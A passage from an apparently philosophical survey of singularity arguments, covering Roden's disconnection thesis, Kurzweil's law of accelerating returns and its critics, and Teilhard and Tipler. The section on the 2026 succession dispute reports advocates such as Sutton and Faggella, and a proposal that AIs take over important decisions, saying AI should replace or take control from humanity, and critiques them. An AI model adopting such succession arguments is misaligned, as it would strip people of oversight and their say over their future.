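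The objection is strong against anyone who cites information theory as evidence for uploading. It doesn't show that uploading is impossible, because an abstraction made for one purpose may fit another. Hayles's history doesn't settle whether a mind is like a game of chess, which can move from a wooden board to a screen halfway through, or like digestion, which can't. A defender of substrate independence may also have better arguments than Shannon's theory.

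Hayles's argument also doesn't apply to much of the singularity debate. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to design better machines, and it could do this without containing anyone's mind or having a mind at all. The same is true of Vinge's first route, through computers alone. If she is right, machines could still surpass people, but Kurzweil's singularity would lose the merger with machines and the promise of living as long as we want, which are most of its appeal.

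One part of her criticism does apply to Good. He treats intelligence as something a machine can have in greater and greater amounts, apart from any body or society. Perhaps human intelligence depends so heavily on having hands, needs and colleagues that an isolated machine would reach a limit. This is an empirical worry, though, and we can test it field by field by looking at how well machines perform. The large volume of AI-written mathematics in 2026 makes it hard to hold that advanced mathematics requires a human body, but it is weaker evidence about work that depends on handling materials or persuading people.

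### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, shares the critical posthumanists' view that there was never a pure human being apart from tools and surroundings. He gives the example of dairy farming, which favoured people who could digest milk as adults, so the first herders unknowingly changed their descendants' bodies. Our ability to calculate with very large numbers likewise depends on written numerals and learned routines. Unlike the critical posthumanists, he uses this picture to say exactly what it would take for something to stop being human.

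He starts from a network that he calls the Wide Human. It consists of biological humans together with the languages, cities, institutions and machines that they depend on and that depend on them. Anything belongs to it if it needs the network in order to keep functioning and contributes something to it. By this definition mobile phones, farm animals and toothbrushes are all "wide humans". A wide descendant is anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the network or by an earlier wide descendant. The disconnection thesis then says that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

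- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Posthumans are therefore descendants that have "gone feral", meaning they can function and reproduce outside the human network. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes this as agential independence. On his account, a robot remains a wide human as long as its existence depends on the functions it has for people.

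The definition of a posthuman doesn't include intelligence, so a posthuman and a superintelligence are different things. An AI that outthinks every mathematician but runs in data centres that people build, power and repair is still a wide human. A swarm of fairly stupid machines that could mine, build and make copies of themselves would be posthuman, although Roden thinks that beings less capable than humans are unlikely to break away. A disconnection could also take many generations and happen without an intelligence explosion, and an intelligence explosion might not produce a disconnection.

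Roden has several reasons for denying that anyone can know beforehand what posthumans would be like. If humans had an essence, such as being rational moral persons, one could work out what posthumans would be by removing part of it, and could judge them by what they lacked. Roden compares this method to theology that describes God only by what God is not. He rejects it because essences play no role in our best scientific explanations. Species arise from differences between particular organisms, and he thinks posthumans would arise in a similarly piecemeal way.

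The definition doesn't help either, because it mentions only independence, which many unrelated technologies might lead to. Posthumans might think together in a format without sentences, and so have nothing we would recognise as beliefs. They might have experiences without being selves, in which case none of them would have a life that could go better or worse for it. Roden offers these as illustrations, not predictions.

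His main reason is that disconnection would probably be "diachronically emergent". A property is emergent in this sense if it results from a process over time and nobody can infer it from the starting state without letting the process run. After it has happened once, people may be able to predict further cases. Roden therefore doesn't think posthumans must be incomprehensible forever. Without a fixed human essence, there is no fixed limit to what humans can understand, and the technology that made posthumans might also make interpreters who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

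This leads Roden to conclude that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves. Our own actions may produce posthumans, so we ought to evaluate the prospect, but we can do so only once they exist. The obvious objection is that some disconnections could, as he admits, quickly kill everyone and leave nobody to evaluate anything. He replies that a precautionary rule strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would forbid almost every decision, while a more reasonable rule needs evidence of harm, which appears only when a disconnection is close. That reply at most justifies going close enough to see the danger, and gives no reason to go further once we have the evidence.

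### Predicting a threshold without predicting what follows

Roden's position creates a dilemma for anyone who forecasts both that successors will come and that life with them will be good. If the successors are very unlike us, nobody can say much about what they will do or whether it will be good. If they are enough like us to predict that life with them will be good, the singularity is not a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the forecaster has to defend that prediction like any other.

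Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which one can only squint at from the corner of one's eye, yet he predicts that after it "our mortality will be in our own hands". Krüger lists the features that Vinge and Kurzweil give the singularity, and they include both human immortality and the impossibility of predicting what follows, although immortality is itself such a prediction. Kurzweil's best reply is that people will merge with the machines, so the successors will still be us. But then he has to give up most of the singularity's strangeness and answer Hayles.

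A forecaster can reply that predicting a threshold does not require predicting what happens after it. "Machines will outperform people at every kind of intellectual work by 2045" is a statement about tasks that people already understand, and anyone alive in 2045 could check it. Vinge gave a range of dates for the threshold and called what came afterwards unknowable, without contradicting himself. This reply defends the claims about whether and when the threshold will be crossed, but it does not support the claim about value.

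Roden doubts that even the threshold is predictable very far ahead. In his view, the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype. He points out that nineteenth-century forecasters could not have foreseen the effects of Boole's and Frege's work on logic, which later became part of the basis for programming languages. This example is persuasive about distant consequences, but sure proof is a high standard for feasibility. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that an atomic bomb was feasible, five years before anyone had one. They greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they were right that it could be built. People can sometimes foresee an unprecedented event when they have a good theory of how it would come about. Singularity forecasters have no comparable theory of intelligence, so Roden's doubt applies more strongly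 to them than to Frisch and Peierls.

Pessimists face the same dilemma, perhaps in a milder form. Someone who predicts that superhuman machines will destroy us is also predicting the behaviour of beings nobody understands. But people need particular temperatures, air and food, and many large-scale uses of the planet would take these away, whatever their purpose. Pessimists may therefore need to assume less about the machines' aims than those who predict paradise, though they must still assume that the machines would act on a very large scale and that nothing would lead them to spare us.

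### The succession dispute of 2026

In August 2014, Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, in a post mentioned in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further part. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He had gone from fearing this role to describing success in it, although he continued to warn about the risks of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

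*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took the post to mean that humanity is building its successor species. Musk did not say that humans should die out. In an interview broadcast two weeks later, which Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents in Chinese, he said that people could not keep final control over AI vastly cleverer than themselves. He said it would treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule. Chimpanzees are endangered, so the comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended. He hopes that an AI trained to be curious and to seek the truth would find human civilisation worth keeping, so he seems to expect people to survive without being in charge.

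The dispute was already under way in May, when Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described a small but growing group of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it is wrong to restrain such machines, and would hand the world over to them even if humans went extinct. The article opens at a New York symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

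In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the new label hides the larger problem. Torres distinguishes people who want separate machines to displace humanity from people who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, but calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Many in the second group would reject that name because they expect ordinary humans to live on beside them. Torres finds this wholly implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other purposes.

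That is a reasonable challenge, but it relies on a confident prediction about beings nobody has met. Posthumans might not care about efficiency above everything, as Torres supposes they would. Torres's question about how the change would come about is stronger. Advocates of a world run by AI have said little about how everyone else would react, and Torres thinks the transition could lead to conflict. The claim that about 8.3 billion people, everyone on Earth, do not want it cannot be literally true, because that number includes the advocates. But if a large majority objected, that would matter both to whether a succession happens and to whether it should.

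Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), is the best-known scientist to defend succession. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. He told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction is not the point, because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, answered that people who want this are "playing dice with humanity's future". Sutton's claims that succession is inevitable and that we should not resist it need separate arguments, since death is also inevitable and most people still think it worth putting off.

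Faggella gives more of an argument for the value of succession. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it, and what matters to him is that the flame goes on. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a worthy successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from these abilities. But a chess program is far better at chess than any child, and nobody thinks it matters more than the child. Moral value requires something besides ability, and consciousness is the usual candidate. The cosmologist Martin Rees makes it a condition in The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an interview with Faggella titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

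Even if a successor were conscious and had greater moral value, that would not obviously entitle anyone to remove less valuable beings, since a universe with room for galaxies full of machines presumably has room for one inhabited planet. Roden's argument raises another problem for Faggella, who wants people to make way only for a successor that deserves it. They would have to judge the successor before giving up control, but if Roden is right, they could judge it properly only after it had become independent, when their verdict might no longer matter.

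In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that he used to believe in succession and still finds the arguments for it compelling, though he now disagrees with them. He grants that no law of science or engineering keeps humans superior to machines, which is a claim about what is possible that both sides can accept.

By November the argument had widened from replacing humans to taking control from them. An essay from the research group Forethought proposes handing important decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral philosophy, arguing that they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. Humans would still exist, but one objection is that they would lose their say. The essay replies that our current course would disenfranchise far more beings in more serious ways. The argument requires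 someone to recognise good moral judgement in a machine before trusting it, which is easier if the machine has been made to reason in ways people can follow and harder the more it resembles Roden's posthumans.

It is unclear how many people in the industry accept such a handover. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei had denied the week before that he or Anthropic supported it. Williams infers the opposite from Amodei's writings and from remarks by other Anthropic leaders. This is weaker evidence of Amodei's views than a plain statement would be, though Williams doubts that the denial was sincere.

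Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent machine was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, "which we cannot stop at this point". His only argument for this outcome was that it was better than everyone dying. He accepted it because he was certain that superintelligence was coming.

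## The law of accelerating returns: cosmic evolution as a curve

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument for expecting superintelligence with near certainty. Kurzweil starts from the falling price of computing and concludes that intelligence will fill the universe. To support this conclusion, he has to show that the acceleration he finds in the past was more than luck and that it will last until 2045.

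### From the price of computing to the fate of the universe

Kurzweil set out the law in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and built his 2005 book on it. Together they give this argument:

1. A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve.
2. Before one technology levels off, people find another that does the same job, and it takes over.
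3. So the chain of technologies keeps improving exponentially, although every link in it eventually stops.
4. The same pattern runs through all evolution, from the first atoms through life and brains to machines, because each stage supplies the tools for the next.
5. So the acceleration will continue, and it will bring the singularity in about 2045.

The evidence about chains of technologies comes mostly from computers. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Their builders had used five techniques in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He expected computing power to keep growing after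 that, because it had already done so through four changes of technique. He also found that the growth was speeding up. The power that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil explains this with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computer power is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computer power, since engineers design chips on computers. So dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, and growth is exponential. Better machines also attract more money, and if spending rises exponentially too, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This follows from the assumptions, but feedback alone doesn't guarantee the kind of acceleration he needs. If new knowledge arrived in proportion to the square root of W, knowledge would grow only as the square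 of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

In the book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on the results of the one before. Over the first four, information is stored successively in the structure of atoms, DNA, brains, and the designs of hardware and software. The fifth begins with the singularity, and in it technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy around it for computation, until the universe "wakes up".

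He supports this history with a chart of major events. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the appearance of cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

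Kurzweil thinks that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, so this century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure comes from adding ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. But it is unclear what quantity he is adding up. We can measure calculations per dollar, but for evolution in general he speaks of growing "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose, and nobody knows how to compare the order in an eye with the order in a printing press.

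### When a trend becomes a law

After several transitions from one computing technique to the next, it is reasonable to expect another, but no law guarantees it. Each transition depended on somebody finding a new technique and on physics allowing one. Similarly, customers of a family shop that has passed from parent to child four times can reasonably expect a fifth handover, but the present owner may not have children.

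Kurzweil removes this uncertainty by claiming that acceleration is a property of evolution itself. If it is, a successor to the silicon chip must appear, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing what the successor will be. By extending an observed trend to all of evolution and then to the future, Kurzweil treats it as a law of nature. Karl Popper considered this confusion of trends with laws the central mistake of historicism.

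The proposed law fits its own first epoch poorly. Atoms formed a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang because the universe had cooled enough for nuclei to hold on to electrons. Existing atoms did not speed up the formation of new ones, so the feedback that is supposed to drive the acceleration was missing. Biological evolution does build on earlier developments, such as DNA and the basic body plans of animals. But natural selection favors survival rather than progress toward technology, and bacteria have survived for billions of years without developing any.

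Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process has almost unlimited resources, because it keeps producing better tools and its surroundings keep offering new options. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculates that we won't come near that limit this century. He may be right that physics leaves computing room to grow, but engineers still have to find a way to use that room.

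Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that a cautious forecaster has to admit present trends might stop or superintelligence might prove infeasible. The cosmic version of the law lets Kurzweil set both doubts aside, because in it the spread of order is the purpose of technological change and the singularity is our destiny. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had also given evolution a destination, though he was open about his theology.

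The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar extrapolation a century earlier. According to Fisher and Severini, he started from the rate at which coal output was doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. By 1909 he had extended it to "Thought", which he believed progressed as regularly as anything in physics. He predicted that the curve of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

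The growth in coal output was real, but it didn't last. Kurzweil could answer that oil, gas and nuclear power replaced some of the coal, as he would expect. Yet the world's total energy use has grown only about fifteenfold since 1900, or roughly four doublings in more than a century. Adams's date falls within a year of technology executives' 2026 announcements, but he got it from a trend that had stopped holding long before then.

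### Choosing the milestones

The claim that acceleration runs through all of evolution depends heavily on the chart of events. Kurzweil says the chart's straight line does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources give the same result. The sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected these lists, has much less confidence in them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One arrived without dates, which he supplied himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Modis grouped the 302 pooled events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical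 milestones. Kurzweil also used them.

Many of the listed events are also steps towards humans, who wrote the lists. Kurzweil's chart includes the first mammals, primates, apes, members of the genus *Homo*, and *Homo sapiens*. Each of these groups lies within the one before, so each has to be younger. Tracing the ancestry of the house cat would produce a similar series ending in cats. After *Homo sapiens*, the chart lists cities, writing, printing and the personal computer, and omits what was happening to all other life.

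The apparent acceleration of history may come partly from how people remember it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the gaps between notable events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, but he asked whether memory created this impression. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, he suggested a rule that individuals and societies give the same amount of memory to ever longer stretches of time as they look further back.

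Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, and that a historian following Schmidhuber's rule gives one page each to the last ten years, the period from 10 to 100 years ago, the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. If each page has room for ten events, the events she lists will be about one year apart on the first page, nine on the second, 90 on the third, and 900 on the fourth. On Kurzweil's chart, her list would form a roughly straight rising line, even though the rate of events never changed.

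The axes make such a line even more likely. The gap between an event and the next cannot be longer than the time since the earlier event, because both happened before the present. For an event 1,000 years ago, the gap might be 300 years or 900, but these two points lie close together on a chart covering ten orders of magnitude.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, draws a further consequence in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that the singularity should already be happening. Kelly argues that anyone who had drawn the chart in 1800 would have found it happening in 1800. Modis's own dates make it possible to check this for recorded history:

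| Milestone | Years to the next one | Gap as a share of its age in 2000 | The same in 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Democracy and city states | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance | 316 | 59% | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 55% | |
| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | 50% | |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 90% | |

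If the share stayed constant, the points would form a straight line pointing to the observer's date. The shares in 1800 vary somewhat more than those in 2000, but both series stay within a fairly narrow range and end at about 90 per cent. Kelly is therefore roughly right about this list, but he goes too far when he says that any such graph must show a singularity now, since a complete record of evenly spaced events would give a flat line.

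Kurzweil accepted much of the objection. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that the milestone charts show only that acceleration has occurred. In his view, a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is plotted on an ordinary scale, and only after checking that the technologies behind the trend won't run out. He had told Drum the same by email (Washington Monthly, *the singularity*, 2005).

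This reply is correct about extrapolation, but it means that the charts can't be used to predict a date, and the problem of memory makes them poor evidence even of acceleration. Modis himself came to wonder about this problem after an acquaintance told him that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone, because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years.

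### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Some researchers in "big history", which treats everything from the Big Bang to the present as one process, think that the milestones do contain a singularity and that Kurzweil missed it. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov divided one year by the gap between events, which gives the number of events per year. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, did the same with Modis's milestones and found that they closely fit

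y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year and y is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives about one milestone every 500 years in 1029, one every ten years in 2009, and two a year in 2028. In 2029 it divides by zero. Such a curve is a hyperbola, and this is singular growth in the strict sense. An exponential curve fits the same points badly. On R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the hyperbola scores 0.999 and the exponential 0.28.

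Korotayev's method gives a singularity date of 2027 for a separate list compiled by Panov. Korotayev's slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), include an earlier estimate of 2004, based on each phase of history being 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

Kurzweil's singularity is a period of extremely fast change, but Korotayev draws the opposite conclusion from the fit. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude near 2029, and thinks the date more probably marks an inflection point, after which global evolution will slow down for a long time. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, another work in big history, also finds a trend towards a singularity within decades but does not expect it to continue. A forecaster who cites these fits as support for Kurzweil's date therefore has to reject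 the interpretations published with them.

A score of 0.999 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the points cover about nine powers of ten. If they were spread evenly across that range, every one of them could miss the line by a factor of 1.5 and the score would still be above 0.99. The gaps can't be longer than the time available, which pushes the points towards a hyperbola regardless of how evolution proceeded. The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence because their compilers shared the same textbooks and point of view.

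Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose a mechanism that could produce such a curve. New things arise when people or natural processes combine existing ones, and the number of possible combinations rises exponentially with the number of things. Growth becomes infinite on a definite date if time is continuous in the model, but if time advances in steps, the numbers grow explosively and remain finite at every date. Bellina and colleagues think real systems are more like the version with steps, so the infinity comes from the mathematics and is of little use for predicting when anything will change.

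They also apply the idea to US patents, which combine existing categories of technology. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of categories. The number of categories increased at a steady rate up to 1980, so patents grew exponentially and the model has no singularity. Even if Kurzweil is right that each stage builds on the one before, growth could be hyperbolic, exponential or slower.

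The predicted date is also unstable. Bellina and colleagues repeat a calculation in which Charlemagne, using data up to the year 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon would have put it 30 years ahead. The best-known date comes from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. On that day it was about 8.3 billion. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt change to a new regime. They noted that the population growth rate had peaked in 1970 and concluded that the change had already begun.

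Unlike the milestones, population can be counted without deciding which events were important. For most of recorded history it grew faster than exponentially, but this stopped about half a century before the predicted date.

### Exponential or S-curve

Modis accepts that change has accelerated, but thinks that the whole curve, and not just each technology in it, is the first half of an S-curve. He uses the logistic curve, on which the speed of growth depends both on how much has grown already and on how much room is left:

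dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the amount so far, M is the ceiling and a is a constant. While X is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential.

The table gives the number of subscribers to a hypothetical telephone company in a town of 100,000 households if growth is exponential at about 10 per cent a year, and if it follows an S-curve that starts in almost the same way. The formulas are Modis's, scaled up to fit the town.

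| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 674 | 669 |
| 10 | 1,832 | 1,799 |
| 20 | 4,979 | 4,743 |
| 30 | 13,534 | 11,920 |
| 40 | 36,788 | 26,894 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 271,828 | 73,106 |

For the first twenty years the two columns differ by 5 per cent or less, so a manager with slightly inaccurate records could not tell which one the company was following. By year 60 the exponential requires almost three subscriptions per household. In year 20 she could have learned from a count of households, but not from the subscriber figures, that exponential growth would not last.

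Modis calculates that when the two curves are 15 per cent apart, growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. From this and a few historical cases, he argues that a technology already having a serious effect on society can grow by at most a factor of about 14, which would be far too little for a singularity.

Modis reports two answers from Kurzweil. Kurzweil agrees that his exponentials will eventually become S-curves, but says they will level off only after the singularity, too far ahead to matter in practice. He also says that when one S-curve ends, another begins. Modis objects that a series of small S-curves usually forms a large one, which levels off too. In his model, the small curves become shorter again as the large one nears its ceiling. If product names at a computer factory change three times as often as they used to, a labourer there could infer that the underlying technology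 is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil would see the same turnover as acceleration.

Neither of them can settle this from the shape of the curve, so the question depends largely on whether Modis can predict ceilings. Using figures up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of deaths in the United States, and in the mid-1990s it levelled off at about that share. But he also announced that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and more than 90 per cent of Americans now use it. He expected a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years for the world outside the United States and the European Union, though he allowed for a new wave of growth later. Well over half the people there are now online.

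Modis's example of American oil turned out to support Kurzweil. Total output since 1859 had closely followed an S-curve, which implied that yearly production would keep falling. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, which started a new S-curve and raised production to the highest level in the country's history. Modis's ceilings also depend on the period he chooses. World population from 1900 to 2009 fits an S-curve that is already flattening, but fitting the figures since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700.

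Modis's two fits to the milestones produced forecasts that can now be checked. The exponential put the next milestone in 2009 and others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with change becoming infinite within about a year after that. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078, and the fastest change in history in the 1990s. The exponential timetable has failed. If the AI systems of the 2020s count as a milestone, the S-curve's forecast was about ten years too late, though Modis had warned that the uncertainty could easily exceed twenty years.

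### Computing since 2001

Kurzweil's concession about the milestone charts leaves the price of computing as his main evidence for dating the singularity. Computing has kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than he predicted in 2001.

The formula in Kurzweil's essay predicts that $1,000 in 2000 dollars would buy about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card launched that January, had a list price of $1,999, or a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 10¹⁴ standard calculations per second, roughly 1/500 of the predicted figure.

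That comparison is somewhat harsh, because Kurzweil assumed a simpler kind of calculation that suits neural networks. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the least precise arithmetic that AI programs use. On this count the card falls short of his forecast by a factor of 15 and is three or four years behind schedule, compared with eight on the stricter count. On either count it is below his estimate for the human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023.

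The pace of growth matters more than the delay. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 15 months on the generous count and every 20 months on the strict one. Kurzweil thought it was already doubling every year and would keep speeding up. Growth has stayed exponential, but the second exponential, which was supposed to shorten the doubling time, has not appeared.

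According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. His earlier formula gives 2026 for the same level. If the doublings continue at their recent pace, the generous count reaches it in about 2031 and the strict count in about 2041. Even the hardware part of the forecast can therefore shift by ten years depending on which arithmetic is counted.

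Modis, by contrast, predicted too little growth. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to increase less than eightfold before growth stopped. Intel's largest processor that year had about three billion transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, a graphics processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, so each piece has more than thirty times as many as the Intel processor.

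Kurzweil expected a sixth technique, probably circuits made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips by about 2020. Instead, engineers kept improving silicon, partly by stacking chips and joining several together, and progress has so far continued without the replacement his law requires.

AI companies have also greatly increased their spending, so they have bought far more computing than falling prices alone would have given them. To his credit, Kurzweil includes rising expenditure in his model. But the model also implies that the extra money should make computing per dollar grow faster, and up to 2025 it had not. If machines do reach human level by 2029, as he predicts, investors' decisions and better training methods will explain more of it than a law he traces back to the first atoms.

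## Purpose in evolution: Teilhard de Chardin, Tipler and the charge of disguised religion

Teleology is explanation by an end. For example, Anna puts the kettle on because she wants tea, and this explanation works because she has the wish before the water boils. For the first few billion years of life on Earth, no organism could wish for anything, so a writer who claims that evolution has an end must find another source for its purpose. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin found that source in God, and Frank Tipler thinks he has found it in the laws of physics.

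### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard (1881–1955) studied fossils as well as theology. The Catholic Church would not let him publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, his main account of evolution, and it appeared only after he died. His argument has four steps:

1. Over time, matter forms more complex things, such as atoms, molecules, cells and animals.
2. The more complex a thing is, the more conscious it is.
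3. Human minds are joining up into a thinking layer around the Earth, the noosphere.
4. The noosphere will go on converging until it passes a critical point and reaches a final unity with God, the Omega Point.

Teilhard measured complexity by the links between parts as well as the number of parts, so a heap of sand is less complex than a cell, however many grains it has. He called the second step the law of complexity and consciousness. The law is plausible for animals, since those with more complex nervous systems generally seem to be aware of more. But Teilhard applied it to everything and concluded that even particles have some kind of inner life, too faint to notice.

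Teilhard wrote in *The Formation of the Noosphere* that the tree of life kept spreading outwards like a fan until humans appeared. Then minds became able to reflect on themselves, and the branches of humankind began to draw together. He saw radio, television and the first electronic computers as the beginnings of a shared brain. He thought that Omega, the last stage of this process, already exists and draws the world towards it. According to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, he identified Omega with Christ.

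Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, reads Teilhard's account of evolution as an early theory of the singularity. He says Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss technical progress accelerating until human intelligence becomes superintelligence. Henry Adams's curve of accelerating thought is older, so the claim depends on the part about superintelligence. Steinhart fits Teilhard's stages into Kurzweil's six epochs without much difficulty. He also updates the theory by replacing consciousness with computation. He defines an object's complexity as the amount of computing needed to simulate it, and counts one computer as more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other can't simulate it.

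This removes the conscious particles but changes the argument. On these definitions, more powerful computers are almost automatically more complex, so we can no longer learn anything about minds from the second step. A definition also can't establish that complexity will keep rising or lead to anything like God.

Teilhard's singularity comes later than Kurzweil's. In Teilhard's version, people and machines first grow together into the noosphere. Once humankind reaches collective maturity, it passes the critical point and leaves matter behind. Teilhard identified this point with the second coming of Christ. He thought expansion into space was a dead end. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, rejects Steinhart's reading because she thinks Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life, not to escape its limits through technology. Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin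 et le « transhumain »*, finds a contradiction in Teilhard's view of human evolution, which may be why each side can quote him.

Teilhard knew that microbes, war or a collision in space could end human life. He wrote that we nevertheless have "higher reasons for being sure" that no such accident will cut evolution short, and he appealed to its past success. But every living species has survived so far, including those about to die out. Ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, lasted more than 300 million years and survived three mass extinctions before dying out with the dinosaurs. The record of life on Earth therefore can't justify Teilhard's confidence, which has to come from his faith.

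The Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) gave history a goal that people would have to work for and might not reach. In *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which his followers published after his death, he argued that humanity's shared duty was to defeat death and use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. People would have to learn to control nature and settle other planets, partly to make room for the returning dead. Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, but he read the biblical prophecies of destruction as warnings of a fate that people could avert if they united in this work.

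### Tipler's final singularity

Tipler also expects the dead to return, and he thinks physics guarantees it. In 1986 he and the cosmologist John Barrow stated the Final Anthropic Principle, that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Tipler at first defended it partly on the ground that it is beautiful, and that beautiful postulates are more likely to be true than ugly ones. Steinhart calls this argument very weak. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, offers something more ambitious, the outline of a proof:

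1. In quantum mechanics, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. Physicists call this unitarity.
2. A black hole that evaporated completely would break this rule, and if the universe expanded for ever, every black hole would evaporate completely.
3. So the universe must stop expanding and collapse.
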